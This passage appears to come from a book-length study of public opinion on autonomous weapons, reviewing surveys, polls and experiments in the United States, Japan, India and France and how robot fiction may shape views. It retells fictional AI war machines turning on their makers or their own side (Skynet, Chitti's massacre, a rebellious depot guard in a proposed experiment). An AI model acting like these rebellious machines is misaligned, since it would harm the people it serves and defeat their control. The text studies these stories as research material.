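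They explained in Good Authority that neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Opposition was about the same whether people read the term "killer robots" or a neutral one, and whether or not they had just gone through the list of films.

Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Asking the film questions first increased opposition further, but only among the most devoted viewers. They concluded that science fiction affects opinions of this kind only when viewers are deeply immersed in it, and that a passing acquaintance with the Terminator is not enough. They thought the general public's opposition came from "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves". The experiment is better evidence that people have these fears than that the fears are legitimate, since a survey cannot show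 whether a fear is justified.

The lack of a priming effect also does not show that the films had no influence. Priming works by bringing to mind something people were not already thinking about, but a question about weapons that choose their own targets may make many Americans think of the Terminator without a prompt. If so, both halves of the sample had the films in mind, and comparing them would show no difference even if the films had influenced everyone. The list also did not give anyone a particular story about a loyal or rebellious machine.

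### What a null result can rule out

The size of the sample limits what such an experiment can detect. The following calculation is an illustration and does not use Young and Carpenter's own data. Suppose that 500 people read one version of a question and 500 read another, and that about half of each group opposes the weapons. Chance alone will make the two percentages differ a little. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance difference, is:

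√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points. If 51% of one group and 50% of the other opposed the weapons, the data would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 5-point fall in opposition to a 7-point rise.

Researchers usually plan experiments to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points here. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 4 points about three times out of four, even though 4% of American adults is about ten million people. The researchers would need nearly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

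A null result from 1,000 people is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. If the phrase "killer robots" had created most of the public's opposition, as the campaign's harsher critics suggest, people who read the dry military wording should have been much less opposed, and in 2013 they were not. The label or the films could still have shifted opinion by a few points, which might matter in a close vote.

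By the same arithmetic, the result for devoted fans is less certain. If they made up a fifth of the sample, each half would include about 100 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups of fans would be about 14 points. Statistical controls can narrow this somewhat, but in so small a group a measured effect must be large to be statistically significant, and such effects often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with more people.

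### Who watches films about killer robots

Young and Carpenter randomly chose who got the film questions first, but not who had spent years watching science fiction, so fans could be more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Someone who already distrusts intelligent machines may enjoy films in which they go wrong. Someone who follows technology news may watch more science fiction and also know more about the weapons' faults, and in the 2013 poll the well-informed were among the people most opposed. Adjusting for age or education does not account for traits that researchers did not measure.

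Surveys on other technologies give a further reason for caution. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI in general. Other researchers have found similar links with support for gene editing and robotic space probes. Heavy viewers may therefore like new technology on the whole but make an exception for weapons, perhaps because of films or because they have thought more than most people about how such weapons could fail.

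Fans who answered the film questions first reacted more strongly, and because the order of the questions was random, this difference is harder to explain by who chooses to watch such films. It suggests that fans connect the films with the weapons when something reminds them. Fans who already opposed the weapons, however, may just have said so more firmly after marking a dozen robot films on a list. The design could also have affected who counted as a fan in the other half of the sample. These respondents reported their viewing after giving their opinion of the weapons, and people who have just condemned killer robots may find it easier to remember films about them.

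Counting the films people have seen also cannot separate the effects of loyal machines from those of rebellious ones. A devoted viewer has probably seen Skynet as well as loyal machines such as R2-D2, Data and the protector in *Terminator 2*. If the loyal machines made this viewer more trusting and the rebellious ones made them more afraid, the survey would measure only the net effect.

### The guardian argument without a film

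Researchers have also tested how much Americans like the idea of Watts and Bode's machine guardians, without mentioning any story to them. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment in which Horowitz asked some people for their opinion of autonomous weapons with no further information and gave others a scenario first. In some scenarios the weapons would protect American troops, and in others they were either more effective than the alternatives or no more effective.

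When given no scenario, 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter's critique of the study. Support rose in scenarios where the weapons seemed more necessary, especially to protect American forces, and where other countries were developing them. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz telling students that people's moral qualms suddenly "go away" once they hear that adversaries already have the technology. He was exaggerating, since many respondents remained opposed even in the scenarios that favored the weapons.

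The two researchers disagreed about what this showed. Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war for cases that no treaty covers. Horowitz thought public opinion was too changeable to support that argument yet. Carpenter answered that he had tested only scenarios that favored the weapons. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if someone had primed people with weapons that "turned on their masters" or slaughtered civilians. People may still hold a moral objection that they set aside because a researcher told them a weapon works and saves their own troops.

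Horowitz replied that he had left out bad scenarios because Carpenter's poll had already shown opposition, and he wanted to test how firm it was. He expected people to be more opposed to a weapon that was definitely worse than the alternatives. He also argued that most people know little about the subject and form an opinion when politicians or campaigners describe it to them, so a question without context measures only a first reaction. Both have a point. Horowitz's experiment shows what happens when people hear and accept one side's case, but in a real debate they would also hear the other side's, and might believe neither.

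Horowitz's results show that promising a weapon will protect the troops wins support if people accept the promise. Survey respondents have to accept it only for the sake of the question, but an official who makes the promise needs the public to believe it. Watching a film in which a machine keeps its promise might make the official easier to believe, though Horowitz's results do not show whether stories have that effect.

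A later experiment separated accuracy from the protection of troops. In June 2022, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka gave 999 Americans a scenario, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, in which a United Nations force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria learns of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can attack it with a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one whose software does. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, but both would keep the force's own soldiers out of danger, so the autonomous one has no advantage in that respect.

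The researchers randomly gave people different information about that risk and asked which drone the commander should use:

- With no figures, only 7% chose the autonomous drone.
- When the two drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which works out at roughly 13% of people.
- When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make the mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, to roughly 60% of people.
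- When the piloted drone was much more likely to make it, the figure was only slightly higher, and the difference from the previous group was not statistically significant.

The jump between the second and third groups is far larger than any effect researchers have found from changing a label or mentioning films. It also complicates what Carpenter learned from supporters in 2013. People rarely bring up protecting foreign civilians as a reason to favor these weapons, but many respond to it when given figures.

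The doubling of support when the risks were equal suggests that people had assumed the machine was worse. A separate survey of 300 Americans supports this. Given the same scenario without figures, respondents estimated on average that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, against 37% for the piloted one. Many of the people who chose the piloted drone in the main experiment explained that a person would be better at telling civilians from insurgents, or that AI was not yet advanced enough. They worried more about mistakes than about rebellion. The researchers suggest that films about machines running amok may have added to this distrust, but they did not test that. News about software errors, or experience with unreliable devices, could have had the same effect.

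About a third of people still chose the human pilot even when the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians. In the survey of 300, people who thought the two drones equally risky also tended to prefer the pilot. Some of them may not have believed the figures, while others may have objected to a machine choosing whom to kill. When the researchers went back to 836 of the original participants a month later, they found limited evidence that those most concerned about human dignity were more opposed to the autonomous drone.

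Accountability, which is central to Sparrow's case against such weapons, had surprisingly little effect on people's views. A group told that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths was no more willing to use the autonomous drone than a group given the same information about risk but no such assurance. In another survey, of 1,037 people, most said it would be harder to hold someone responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who believed this were no more likely than others to reject the drone. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would answer for the deaths in either case.

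In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested whether the type of enemy matters, since Americans might approve almost anything against terrorists. Their new experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China described the enemy to some people as a terrorist group and to others as an aggressive state. The type of enemy made no significant difference, and information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries.

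Views of AI in general may matter more than any argument about weapons. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 Americans, about six military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that the least popular use in every country was a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain. This does not prove that Americans have become more accepting of autonomous weapons since 2013, because a battlefield defense system sounds more acceptable than machines that decide whom to kill.

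The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Even for the fully autonomous system, that belief was about four times as strongly related to people's answers as a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see AI as powerful and want their own country to have it before rivals do, although their survey could not test this. If so, a film that convinces people that AI is dangerous could increase their support for its use by their own army.

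### Giving people a story

Experiments that give people actual fiction are more relevant, because neither a list of films nor a paragraph about a drone is much like watching a film, but these experiments have not dealt with autonomous weapons. The psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues in Germany and Austria showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role and others a film without one, and questioned them at two different times. People who had seen the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots were. Those with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to interact with them.

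Only the first step in this chain is based on a comparison of people whom the researchers assigned to different films. The later steps are correlations, and someone who was already comfortable with robots might have both understood the film better and been more willing to accept a robot. Appel and the psychologist Martina Mara found that people who read a short science fiction story before meeting an android thought the android less eerie than people who had read a factual leaflet or nothing. In an experiment published in 2025, a combination of stories and pictures improved attitudes to humanlike service robots.

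These results suggest that a story can make a strange machine seem familiar and easier to accept. That is plausibly how Bobby, Laumer's talkative old tank, won over the townspeople, and perhaps some of Laumer's readers. But a person may like the idea of a robot that serves coffee and still object to one meant to kill. Familiarity could even make people more wary of an armed robot if the story had shown them what it could do.

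*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories popular with young adults, such as *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenager leads a revolt against a brutal government. People who had just read or watched such stories were more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified. Violent action scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films did not have this effect, so violence alone did not cause it. Jones and Paris found no evidence that dystopian stories made people trust their government less or feel powerless, although many commentators had assumed they would.

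So a story can change a political judgment, at least for a while, but guesses about its effect based on the plot may be wrong. The obvious guess that stories about rebellious war machines reduce support for autonomous weapons, and stories about loyal ones raise it, therefore needs testing too.

*Great Expectations?*, a 2019 survey by Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer, seems to be the closest anyone has come to separating good fictional robots from bad ones. Horstmann and Krämer asked people which of 16 films and series about robots they had seen, how well they remembered them, and where they would place the main robot characters on a scale from negative to positive. This is better than counting films, because two people can judge the same film's robot differently. People who knew fictional robots they considered bad were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. But it is unclear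 which causes which, since a person who expects robots to be dangerous may judge a fictional one more harshly. The questions were about social robots, and a robot can be a sympathetic character without being loyal to anybody.

### Loyal machines against rebellious ones

No published experiment appears to have compared people's opinions of autonomous weapons after giving them stories about loyal or rebellious war machines. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review published in Hungary in 2026, covers English-language research up to 2025 and concludes that the effects of such fiction are complex and depend heavily on context. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, the registered plan for a May 2026 experiment with about 1,500 American adults, compares autonomous weapons with AI judges and varies how much human oversight they have, but does not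 involve fiction.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give three groups different versions of a short story about a machine guarding a supply depot in wartime, changing only how it behaves at the crucial moment. In the obedient version, it stops firing on its commander's order. In the honorable version, it refuses its commander's order to shoot prisoners, and in the rebellious version, it turns its guns on its own side. A fourth group would read about a human guard at the same depot, because any war story might affect opinions of weapons, and a fifth would read nothing.

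The researchers would also have to separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of a happy ending. If the obedient machine always saves lives and the rebel always causes a massacre, readers may be reacting to the number of deaths. Some versions should therefore end badly even though the machine stays loyal, for example because it obeys an order based on false information. Using several different plots would also help keep the result from depending on the charm of one character.

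Afterward everyone would answer the same questions about a realistic weapon. The questions should measure trust and perceived controllability separately by asking whether people would rely on the weapon and whether they think its crew could stop it. An effect on trust but not on perceived controllability would be worrying. The researchers could then use the risk figures from *Algorithmic Aversion?* to test whether people who had read about a loyal machine were quicker to believe that a drone was accurate, or slower to change their minds when it was not.

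The researchers should ask about film viewing in a separate survey some weeks earlier, which would avoid the problem in Young and Carpenter's design. They should also ask about the weapons again a month after people read the story, to see whether the effect has faded or grown. In a 2007 experiment, Appel and Tobias Richter found that the persuasive effect of a fictional story grew over time, perhaps because people remembered what they had read and forgot that it was made up.

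Such an experiment would need far more people than the earlier ones. By the same calculation as before, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups requires nearly 1,600 people in each, or about 8,000 for all five groups. Comparing several plots and endings, or looking separately at science fiction fans, would take more. This would be expensive but feasible, since the survey by Jungherr and colleagues was larger.

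It is harder to get meaningful answers. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) discuss experiments that simulate future technologies and measure how people react to them. They think many scientists avoid such work because of serious threats to its validity, and they suggest unusual, immersive methods to help address them. A person who fills in a form about an imaginary drone risks nothing by trusting it. Researchers could instead put participants in a simulated battle where they had to decide, under time pressure, whether to let a machine fire. This would be closer to what the Patriot crews had to do in 2003. Researchers could then count how often participants who had read each story overruled the machine.

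Even a well-run experiment would measure the effect of one more story on people who have already seen many. Participants who read nothing would still know about Skynet and R2-D2. If the loyal story had no effect, the reason might be that decades of films had already shaped opinions as much as such stories can. An effect would show that these stories can change opinions, but not how much of current public opinion comes from them. Researchers cannot form a control group of Americans who grew up without films like The Terminator. They can compare countries with different robot fiction, as Bode and colleagues did in France, India, Japan and the United States, although such countries also differ in many other ways.

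## Comparing Japan, India, France and the United States

Poll results do not fit the simplest theory about friendly fictional robots, that they make people accept autonomous weapons. Japan's best-loved robot is a kind and brave boy, and generations of children have grown up with him, but in a 2020 poll, Japanese opponents of the weapons outnumbered supporters by about five to one. Support was highest in India, where the most famous robot film shows an android turning on people and killing them. This comparison is a crude test, because countries differ in many ways besides their fiction.

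### Astro Boy and the Tachikomas

Osamu Tezuka began drawing *Tetsuwan Atomu*, known in English as *Astro Boy*, in 1952, and a television series followed in 1963. A scientist builds the robot Atom to replace his dead son, then sells him to a circus because he will never grow up. A kinder scientist takes him in, and Atom spends most of the stories protecting people and other robots. He looks harmless but has 100,000 horsepower and machine guns in his hips. He can also tell good people from bad ones, which real weapons cannot do.

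Tezuka's robots live under laws rather like Asimov's, which oblige them to serve people and never harm them, but Atom still decides for himself who needs his help. In a newspaper serial from the late 1960s, he travels back in time to Vietnam and stops American aircraft from bombing villagers. This makes him an honorable machine, whereas one of his best-known opponents, a huge robot called Pluto, is an obedient one. In "The Greatest Robot on Earth" (1964–65), a sultan orders Pluto to destroy the seven strongest robots in the world, and Pluto attacks them only because he was told to. These stories could easily teach a child to love robots and to distrust anyone who wants an army of them.

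Many war machines in later Japanese series have no loyalty of their own because a person drives them, as in *Mobile Suit Gundam* (1979). The Tachikomas in *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex* (2002) are closer to Laumer's Bolos. These small, talkative tanks have childlike voices and work for a government security unit. They regularly pool their memories, which should keep them identical, but they begin to develop personalities and ask about death. Their commander, Major Kusanagi, decides she cannot rely on such unpredictable weapons, so she has them disarmed and sends them back to the laboratory. Three later return unarmed and die saving a member of the unit. In the second season, the Tachikomas crash the satellite that houses their minds into a nuclear missile to protect a city of refugees.

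Kusanagi acts in line with Directive 3000.09, since her tanks, the Tachikomas, are showing the kind of "unanticipated emergent behavior" that testers are supposed to look for. Viewers love the Tachikomas for this same behavior, which happens to help the right side, as similar behavior does in Laumer's "Field Test".

### Atom in the newspapers

Bernhard Seidl, a Japan specialist at the University of Vienna, studied the Japanese debate for a chapter in the volume edited by Bächle and Bareis. He examined material from the government, political parties and campaigners, and 171 articles on autonomous weapons published in the three largest national newspapers from 2013 to April 2023. About a third of the articles mention science fiction, most often the Terminator, then Atom and then Doraemon, a robot cat who looks after a schoolboy.

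Journalists tend to present Atom as typically Japanese and the Terminator as foreign. According to a 2015 article, Western films usually make people and artificial intelligence enemies, while many Japanese films make them friends. But affectionate portrayals of robots can also be used to argue against arming them. In a 2003 opinion piece about then-hypothetical combat robots, the writer imagines Atom screaming, "Don't use robots like that!"

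The phrase "killer robot" appears in almost half of the articles, usually without quotation marks. Japanese writers had used it since the 1980s for the villains of comics and films. Seidl thinks it probably entered the weapons debate through translations of campaigners' material. The Association for Aid and Relief, a Japanese group that helped found the international campaign, produced a booklet for schools with a red-eyed robot and a smoking gun on the cover. This image was closer to Hollywood's robots than the international campaign's mascot, David Wreckham, who was friendly and unarmed.

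Officials and experts know the films too. When he was foreign minister, Tarō Kōno used the Terminator to illustrate the risks of AI weapons. Heigo Satō, the political scientist the newspapers quote most often on the subject, complained that the image was unrealistic and only stirred up fear. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the articles began to name actual drones and their manufacturers. Seidl sees these weapons starting to replace the imaginary ones, as one would expect if people had used films to fill a gap in their knowledge.

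The articles show which robots journalists expect their readers to recognize, but not what readers conclude from them. Scharre suggests in *Army of None* that because Japanese culture often treats robots as protectors, some people there may not see autonomous weapons as inherently wrong. Seidl found little evidence in real life of the unusual fondness for robots that foreigners often attribute to the Japanese. For example, the government has promoted care robots for the elderly for years, but they have proved unpopular with nursing home staff.

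A 2009 experiment supports the same conclusion. Karl MacDorman and two colleagues compared faculty at a Japanese university with faculty at an American one. The Japanese had much more experience with robots, but in a test of quick mental associations, both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with people. University teachers are not typical of either country, but if Atom had made robots seem harmless, the effect would probably have appeared in the Japanese group.

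### Chitti's red chip

In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), also known as *Robot*, a scientist named Vaseegaran builds an android, Chitti, to replace Indian soldiers in war. Chitti is obedient at first, then rebels, and later obeys again. At an official test, a rival scientist, Bora, orders Chitti to stab Vaseegaran, and it starts to do so. Chitti fails the test for being too obedient, a judgment Arkin would agree with.

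Vaseegaran responds by giving Chitti human emotions. Chitti falls in love with Vaseegaran's fiancée and humiliates him, and he breaks the robot up and throws it away. Bora rebuilds it with a red chip that makes it malicious. Chitti kills Bora, kidnaps the fiancée, makes an army of copies of itself and fights government troops, killing many. Vaseegaran eventually removes the chip, and Chitti apologizes and takes itself apart when he tells it to. Its remains end up in a museum, where it says it was dismantled because it "had begun to think."

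The film supports at least two explanations of what went wrong. Its last line suggests that the machine was dangerous because it could think for itself, while the plot suggests that the danger came from Bora, who wanted a killer and had access to the hardware. Chitti's loyalty depends on one removable part, much as the protector's in *Terminator 2* depends on who last programmed it.

The sequel, *2.0* (2018), brings Chitti back to fight the spirit of a dead bird expert, which has taken control of the city's mobile phones. Chitti is too weak to win without the red chip, so its allies put it back in. The chip that caused the massacre in the first film becomes a weapon for the right side, and the sequel ends with Chitti and other robots working for the government.

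In *Ra.One* (2011), a Hindi superhero film, the protector and the threat come from the same technology. A game designer creates a hero, G.One, and a more powerful villain, Ra.One. The villain escapes the game to hunt down the designer's son for playing too well, and the boy brings G.One out to protect him. Ra.One's name sounds like Ravana, the demon king of the epic *Ramayana*, and G.One's sounds like *jeevan*, the Hindi word for life.

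Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan discuss these films in their chapter of the volume edited by Bächle and Bareis, because Indians often named them in a survey about AI in war. A few people named an older work, the *Mahabharata*. Bode and Mohan presume they were thinking of its mythical weapons, such as the god Krishna's discus, which finds its target by itself and returns to his hand. The discus may be the purest obedient machine in any of these stories, since its power comes from Krishna and it has no will of its own. Its users also don't have to worry about anyone else using it, because only a god can throw it.

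### Four stories about AI in war

The survey was the work of Bode and colleagues, who wanted to know which stories about AI weapons people in different countries recognized. They started from a catalog by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at Cambridge who had reviewed about 300 mostly English-language works and found eight common stories about AI. Four are hopes and four are fears, and each hope has a matching fear. Bode and colleagues chose two of these pairs and rewrote them to be about weapons:

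- Dominance, a hope, in which AI leads to smarter and more capable weapons. People can use these "to both attack and protect the humans which created them".
- Uprising, the matching fear, in which a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its makers.
- Gratification, a hope, in which AI gives people "various forms of companionship including friendship, guardianship and service".
- Alienation, the matching fear, in which AI raises questions about what it means to be human and whether a machine can learn it.

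The loyal war machine has no category of its own. The protector in *Terminator 2* fits dominance because it is a capable weapon that protects people, but it also fits gratification because it is a guardian and a kind of friend. Someone who grew up reading Laumer's Bolo stories could reasonably choose either. The wording of dominance is also ambiguous. It presumably refers to people using the weapons to attack enemies and protect themselves, but read literally, it describes weapons that attack their own makers, so someone thinking of Skynet could have chosen it too.

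YouGov surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers had planned to survey China and Russia instead of France and India, but YouGov could not get permission from the Chinese and Russian authorities.

People in all four countries knew the dominance story best. In India, 395 people recognized it, while 292 recognized gratification, the least familiar of the four stories. People in every country also named dominance most often as the greatest influence on their thinking. Uprising came second except in Japan, where it had little influence and 34% of respondents said that none of the stories had influenced them.

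India had the lowest share of respondents giving that answer on either of the two published figures. The share is 9% in the journal article on all four countries and 5% in the chapter by Bode and Mohan, apparently from the same 510 people. Neither publication explains the difference, which amounts to about 20 respondents.

When people could answer in their own words, Bode and colleagues found little enthusiasm for AI as a route to military superiority, so the success of dominance should not be read as support for loyal machines. Many respondents, especially Americans, feared that the wrong people would use the weapons, and many others feared malfunctions. One American thought it could be very dangerous for "one powerful person" to control such weapons. An Indian respondent worried about software glitches and bad connections. These concerns were closer to those of the makers of *Slaughterbots*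 or the investigators of the Patriot accidents than to those of the heroes of *The Terminator*.

Several French respondents still worried about losing control of AI, including one who feared that it would "surpass its creators". No French respondent mentioned a French story about AI weapons, but some quoted a line attributed to the Renaissance writer François Rabelais, that science without conscience is only the ruin of the soul. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and did not analyze them statistically, so their article does not establish how much more common one fear was than another.

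### Did fiction change their minds about regulation?

Bode and colleagues also asked people directly whether popular culture had influenced their views on government regulation of AI weapons. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France. In Japan 51% were unsure. The article's conclusion includes France among the countries where most people said yes, which contradicts its own figure of 39%.

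A "yes" does not show the direction of the influence. *Enthiran* could have frightened one person into wanting a ban and persuaded another that good robots need no rules, and both would have answered "yes". A follow-up question asking people to explain should have separated them, but the most common answer in every country was that they did not know, from 42% in the United States to 50% in India, 58% in France and 76% in Japan. Another 15% of the Indian answers were unusable, including text copied from websites and some that an AI seemed to have written.

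A few people gave a clear account. A French viewer of *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series about household robots, said it had taught them about the difficulties of inventing a new intelligence and the need for laws to prevent abuse. An Indian respondent said films had shown the negative side of AI weapons, "so it makes me think". Others cited Asimov. One French respondent treated the Three Laws as if they were already in force, and was distressed that the military lobby seemed ready to break them.

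The most interesting answer for the theory about friendly robots came from a respondent in Japan, who supported regulation because there was "no guarantee that AI will function as flawlessly as depicted in pop culture". Fiction about reliable machines had apparently given this person a standard they did not expect real machines to meet. Such fiction could make people more cautious, but a single answer cannot show how often this happens.

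The questionnaire's design probably increased the number of people who said that fiction had influenced them. Before reaching that question, respondents had looked at pictures of AI weapons, gone through a list of 15 films and series that included *The Terminator*, and considered four types of story. Young and Carpenter had varied the order of their questions to measure this kind of effect, but nothing in the four-country article indicates that Bode and colleagues did the same. They did not set out to prove cause and effect, and they acknowledge that they were asking for a lot of introspection, which the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment were poor at.

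The respondents had signed up to answer online surveys for points, and the Indian questionnaire was in English, which only a minority of Indians speak. English-speaking Indians are likely to have seen more American films than other Indians, so the study may overstate how widely American stories are recognized in India.

### What the polls found

Ipsos has asked more directly about support for the weapons, in polls that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned. Its interviewers described weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention", contrasted them with the drones in use at the time, and asked people how they felt about using such weapons in war. They did not mention robots or fiction.

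In a late 2018 Ipsos poll of 26 countries, support for autonomous weapons was highest in India, where half of respondents supported them and 37% opposed them. Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* reports that opposition was 52% in the United States and 48% in Japan. Japan, India, Israel and Brazil were the only countries where opponents were not a majority.

The next poll, which began in November 2020, weakened any evidence of Atom's influence in that result. Japanese opposition was 59% and American opposition 55%, according to figures published by Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 29% of Japanese respondents were unsure, which leaves only about 12% in support. Indian support had risen to 56%, and India was the only one of 28 countries with a majority in favor.

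Japan's 11-point change is probably not due to sampling error, since Ipsos puts the precision of a poll of 1,000 people at about 3.5 points either way. Growing up with Atom cannot explain a change over two years, so the cause must be more recent, or perhaps some people who had been unsure made up their minds. India's six-point rise could be chance, because its sample was only about 500 people.

The United States, where *The Terminator* was made, was less opposed in both polls than the average across all countries, which was 61% each time. This does not fit a simple theory that frightening films increase opposition either. Most of the reasons opponents gave in 2020 would also apply to a loyal machine. Two-thirds said that letting machines kill crossed a moral line, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable. Technical failures, which might be less common in a well-made machine, worried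 42%.

The Indian respondents were more urban, better educated or richer than the general population, as Ipsos warns. The polls therefore show that connected, relatively prosperous Indians favored autonomous weapons, but they don't show what other Indians think. The same warning applies to a later poll, for which Ipsos interviewed 20,025 people in September and October 2024 on behalf of Lex International. That poll covered all four countries, but Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes only the methods and gives no results by country.

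### Antimilitarism, security and trust in AI

Japan's history since 1945 may explain its opposition better than its fiction does. Its constitution, in effect since 1947, renounces war and forbids the country to have an army, although governments have long interpreted it as allowing forces for self-defense. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared that they would never do research for war. Several Japanese respondents answered Bode and colleagues' questions about fiction by condemning war altogether, and people who object to all weapons will object to autonomous ones even if they love Atom.

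Japan's peace constitution may matter less to this debate than outsiders assume. Seidl found only one newspaper article out of 171 that discussed it, an interview with the roboticist Hirose, who had signed an international letter against autonomous weapons and said that Japan must not cross certain lines while it had a peace constitution. But journalists may leave the constitution out because readers take it for granted. Pollsters could check by asking Japanese and American respondents about an ordinary crewed bomber as well as an autonomous weapon. If the gap between Japanese and American opposition were the same for both, it would have little to do with robots.

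The Japanese government favors autonomy in weapons more than the public does. It says it will not develop lethal weapons that are completely beyond human control, but its defense ministry has also written that weapons with some autonomy could reduce human error and save manpower, which appeals to armed forces recruiting from a shrinking population. In Geneva, Japan at first preferred to wait and see, and its position is now close to the American one. Japanese officials and the public grew up with the same comics, so Atom cannot easily explain the gap between their views.

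Many Japanese respondents chose "unsure", which also makes the countries harder to compare. Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in East Asia tend to avoid extreme answers in surveys. If so, some of the differences between countries come from how people answer surveys. Indian respondents seldom chose "unsure" and may have been more inclined to say yes to any question, including whether fiction had influenced them.

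In India's case, Bode and Mohan point to security, since the country has political conflicts with its neighbors and border skirmishes are regularly in the news. One respondent thought AI would be "very helpful to our Indian Army" in protecting people from war. The government has been investing in such technology, and in 2022 it published a catalog of 75 defense products that use AI. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) discusses India's opposition to a binding treaty and its continued support for the Geneva expert talks while other governments look for a faster route. India also abstained on a 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine, Israel, Poland and Türkiye among the others that abstained, and several of these countries are at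 war or fear they soon will be.

Indian diplomats told the Geneva meeting in 2021 that autonomy "would impart more precision and accuracy and would avoid human errors". This claim closely resembles the machine guardian that Watts and Bode found in American papers, and the diplomats could as easily have taken the idea from those papers as from a film.

However, danger from neighbors does not reliably make the public favor autonomous weapons. In the 2018 poll, 74% of respondents opposed them in South Korea, which faces a hostile nuclear power. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, although the Turkish government later abstained at the UN, as did India's.

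General confidence in AI may better explain Indian opinion. Bode and colleagues mention surveys in which people in India, Brazil, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people elsewhere did, and Brazil was also among the countries where less than a majority opposed autonomous weapons in 2018. In the nine-country survey of January 2026, which did not include India or Japan, the belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Films such as *2.0*, in which the robots end up serving the state, might have added to this confidence, but their producers might equally have been catering to an audience that already had it.

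Rosendorf and colleagues studied four countries with different films and politics and found that facts about a weapon seem to affect people in much the same way wherever they live. Researchers could repeat that experiment in Japan and India, asking people some weeks beforehand which robot stories they knew. They could then see whether Japanese people who have read *Astro Boy* are any quicker than other Japanese people to believe that a machine is accurate. Comparing people within Japan would hold the country's constitution and neighboring states constant.
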